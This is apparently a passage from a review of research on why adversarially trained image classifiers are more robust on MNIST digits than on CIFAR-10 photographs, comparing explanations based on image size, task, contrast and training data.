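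The theorem also counts any change that leads to a new label, including one that turns a 3 into a real 8. Schmidt and colleagues raise this objection to other researchers' similar theorem, which applies equally to human vision. Such a theorem can't explain why networks misread images that people still read correctly.

To separate image size from content, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the L2 distance between any two digits. They proved that the unavoidable vulnerability stays the same if the perturbation budget doubles too. It can't be higher, because a classifier can average each two-by-two block and run an ordinary MNIST classifier on the smaller image, and averaging shrinks a change of size 2ε to ε or less.

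This held in their experiments with adversarially trained networks, where each doubling of width and height roughly doubled the change needed to fool the network. Ordinary networks became easier to fool on larger digits, but the theorem shows that better classifiers for those digits must exist, so this was a weakness of the networks' training.

This result is compatible with the finding that a classifier needs more training examples to be robust as the number of pixels grows. In the Gaussian dataset, each additional pixel adds its own noise, which the classifier has to learn to discount, whereas pixels copied from their neighbours add no new noise.

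A comparison with CIFAR-10 is also evidence against image size as the explanation. An MNIST digit enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels has about as many values (3,136) as a CIFAR-10 photograph (3,072), and both datasets have ten classes. Yet networks were much easier to fool on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute this to the greater complexity of photographs, in which neighbouring pixels are less strongly related and images of one class vary more, making U smaller.

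That explanation is plausible but untested. They didn't measure U for either dataset, and enlarged digits and photographs also differ in colour, in the spread of pixel values and in how hard they are to classify. The experiment rules out the number of pixels as the main cause, but it doesn't show that variety is the cause rather than one of these other differences. Ding and colleagues' saturated photographs make the explanation less certain, because they showed much the same objects in much the same variety of poses as the originals but were far easier to defend.

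### The images or the task?

MNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in both its images and what the classifier has to recognise. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, tried to separate the effects of these two differences. They used LeNet, the much larger ResNet-50, and a network with a single hidden layer of 7,500 units. For each design, they trained 20 networks on each dataset without adversarial training, starting from the same 20 sets of random weights. They enlarged the digits to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels so the same networks could process both datasets.

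Networks usually start with higher clean accuracy on digits, which would bias a direct comparison. Kunhardt and colleagues therefore measured accuracy f(ε) under FGSM at nine budgets from 0 to 0.3 and calculated

R = (1 / (0.3·f(0))) · ∫ f(ε) dε, with ε running from 0 to 0.3.

R is the average accuracy over these budgets divided by clean accuracy. If accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to 40%, R is 0.75, the same as for a fall from 100% to 50%. By this measure, fully trained networks of all three designs were more robust on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.

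Kunhardt and colleagues then blended the datasets by averaging random digits with random photographs, and trained each network to name either the digit or the object. After the first pass through the training data, networks that named the digit were more robust than networks that named the object, though both were trained on the same kind of image. The researchers concluded that the task affects robustness. The images also had an effect, since networks that named digits in blends were less robust than networks trained on plain MNIST.

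The blends don't separate the two causes cleanly. Averaging halves the contrast of both pictures, so ink and background in the digit differ by only 0.5, while the attacker's budget stays the same. Lower contrast could explain why digits were harder to defend in blends than in MNIST. Comparing the tasks has a similar problem. Changing the label also changes which part of the image the classifier must use and how strongly that part stands out, because the digit is a bold shape and the object often has much fainter outlines.

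The study also used FGSM, a weak attack, on undefended networks, so it compares how quickly they fail. It doesn't show which dataset benefits more from adversarial training.

SVHN is a more natural comparison because it has the same ten digits as MNIST, but in photographs of house numbers. It also has more training images, with 73,257 in its standard set against MNIST's 60,000. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained SVHN network classified 91.68% of clean images correctly, but only 54.17% under attack with perturbations of up to 0.031. Their two MNIST networks still classified 97% and 98% correctly with perturbations of up to 0.1, about three times as large. The SVHN result is much closer to the 43.51% the same method achieved on CIFAR-10 than to the MNIST results.

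A digit-recognition task is therefore not enough to make a dataset easy to defend. The comparison isn't perfect, because house numbers come in many fonts, often with parts of neighbouring digits in the picture, and the closest images of different classes are nearer to each other in the house-number dataset than in any of the others. But these are all features of the images, so the images are a better explanation for the difference than the task.

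### Comparing the explanations

Ding and colleagues come closest to isolating a cause, because they changed pixel values while keeping the labels, the number of images and the network design fixed. Their most informative comparison is between the two thresholded datasets, in which every pixel is black or white. On both digits and photographs, PGD lowers the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by less than one percentage point from its clean level. The remaining gap, 98.1% to 79.7%, is almost entirely due to clean accuracy. Photographs are harder to recognise, and thresholding them destroys useful detail, but they are no longer especially vulnerable to attacks at these budgets.

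The amount of training data is another cause, and researchers have varied it directly. Schmidt and colleagues explain how it interacts with pixel values. A gap between black and white lets a simple filter remove the attack, so the network doesn't have to learn robustness from examples. Photographs have no such gap, so the network has to learn from the data which faint differences to ignore. But Ding and colleagues found that thresholded digits and thresholded photographs responded differently to larger training sets, so data needs depend on more than pixel values.

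The evidence for the other explanations is only correlational. Average distance between classes tends to rise with robust accuracy, but digits with equal average distances had different robust accuracies. Ranking the datasets by smallest distance relative to the perturbation budget also gives the wrong order. Variety is consistent with the difference between enlarged digits and photographs, but so are several other features. A convincing test would have to change variety while holding pixel values and contrast fixed. The evidence for an effect of the task comes mainly from blended images with unequal contrast.

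Work from 2025 and 2026 has made some of these comparisons more precise but hasn't settled them. The RobustBench results show that CIFAR-10 classifiers are still less robust than MNIST classifiers, even with thousands of times more training images. Kaulen and colleagues found that the original digits, which have grey edges, are still harder to certify than thresholded ones. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) continues the geometric approach, using networks with random weights. Such networks have not learned from any dataset, so their weaknesses can't by themselves explain why adversarial training works so much better on digits than on photographs.
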